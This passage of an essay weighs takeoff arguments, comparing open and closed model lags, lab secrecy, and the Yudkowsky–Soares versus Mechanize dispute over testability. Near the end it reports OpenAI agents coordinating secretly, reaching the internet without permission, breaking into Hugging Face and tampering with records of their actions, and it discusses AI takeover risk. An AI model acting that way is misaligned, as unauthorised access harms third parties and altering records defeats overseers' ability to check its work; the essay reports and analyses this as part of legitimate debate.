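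Human review also matters less where a computer can do the checking. Chan and colleagues write that recent models have improved in mathematics and coding by attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. Automatic checking weakens the argument that clever minds waste their effort on wrong ideas. AI research can partly be checked this way, because an agent can often test a change to a program quickly, but biology mostly can't.

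### Does one project pull away?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long a leader keeps its advantage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open model with the first public closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, so followers have stayed within months of the leaders for some time.

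Other measures give broadly similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts open models' average lag behind closed ones since January 2026 at four months. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a September ranking were closed and the next four were open. However, *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, which would make the true gap wider than the usual estimates.

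These comparisons cover only released models, and the labs have stronger ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump and otherwise the same pace of progress, while its internal models show a sustained acceleration. If a company uses its best model for research before selling it, rivals may underestimate its lead.

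Hanson had argued that information leaks. Anthropic seems to see the same danger, since it said its redactions removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model. Secrecy may slow the spread of an advance, but a project will not keep a method to itself for long if competitors can steal or rediscover it within months.

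How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. If progress sped up tenfold, as Chan and colleagues think possible, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The follower would speed up too, so the lead might stay the same in days, but the gap in ability on any given date would grow. The labs' present closeness is therefore good evidence against a local takeoff now, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

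In 2023, before METR had measured anything at Anthropic, Hanson still expected the next jump in growth within a few centuries. The lag figures fit his expectation that gains spread, but a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would come far sooner than he suggested. A lasting acceleration would look like the start of a new growth mode if it occurred across many labs, but would favour Yudkowsky if it occurred at one lab and the others fell further behind each month.

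### Yudkowsky's present case and the charge that nobody can test it

Yudkowsky set out his current position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares. The passages that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* rely less on speed than his 2008 posts did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences that its makers neither choose nor predict, and that these are very unlikely to match human ones. They add that engineers can test their methods only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could. On their view, a slow takeoff could still end in disaster. They compare AI to enslaved dragons, which would be just as deadly once fully grown, however long they took to grow.

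Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in AI development continuing. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines is "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day, and almost nobody catches it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly chatbot proves little, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The three critics reply that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies might likewise be generous or a poisoner, but that poisoning is an implausible explanation without particular evidence of murderous intent.

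The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know a good deal about why colleagues bring cookies, and companies do train chatbots to be agreeable. An AI that could not survive without people would also gain nothing by attacking them, so both sides should have expected no attacks so far. But this defence means that the behaviour of today's systems cannot count against the theory, which is the critics' point. Yudkowsky would need to say what a somewhat stronger system would do if he were wrong.

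Chan and colleagues describe an incident since the essay appeared that bears on the dispute. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. This is more serious than an occasional rude chatbot, but it doesn't show that the agents had alien goals. Cheating to pass a test would explain much of it, and Barnett and colleagues already accept cheating as a real risk.

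The charge of unfalsifiability applies less well to forecasts of a takeoff. The AI Futures Project published a dated scenario, *AI 2027*, and then checked it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 per cent. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had therefore overestimated progress on one measure and underestimated it on another. This shows that people who expect an intelligence explosion can make predictions that can be proved wrong, though it does not make Yudkowsky's claims about an AI's motives testable.

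Barnett and colleagues' positive argument also depends on how fast AI advances. They think developers can make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and fixing them, because AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. If those stages take three years and a company releases a new model every three months, it has 12 chances to learn from its mistakes. If research speeds up tenfold, the stages take less than four months, and the company may have only one chance unless it also releases and tests its models faster.
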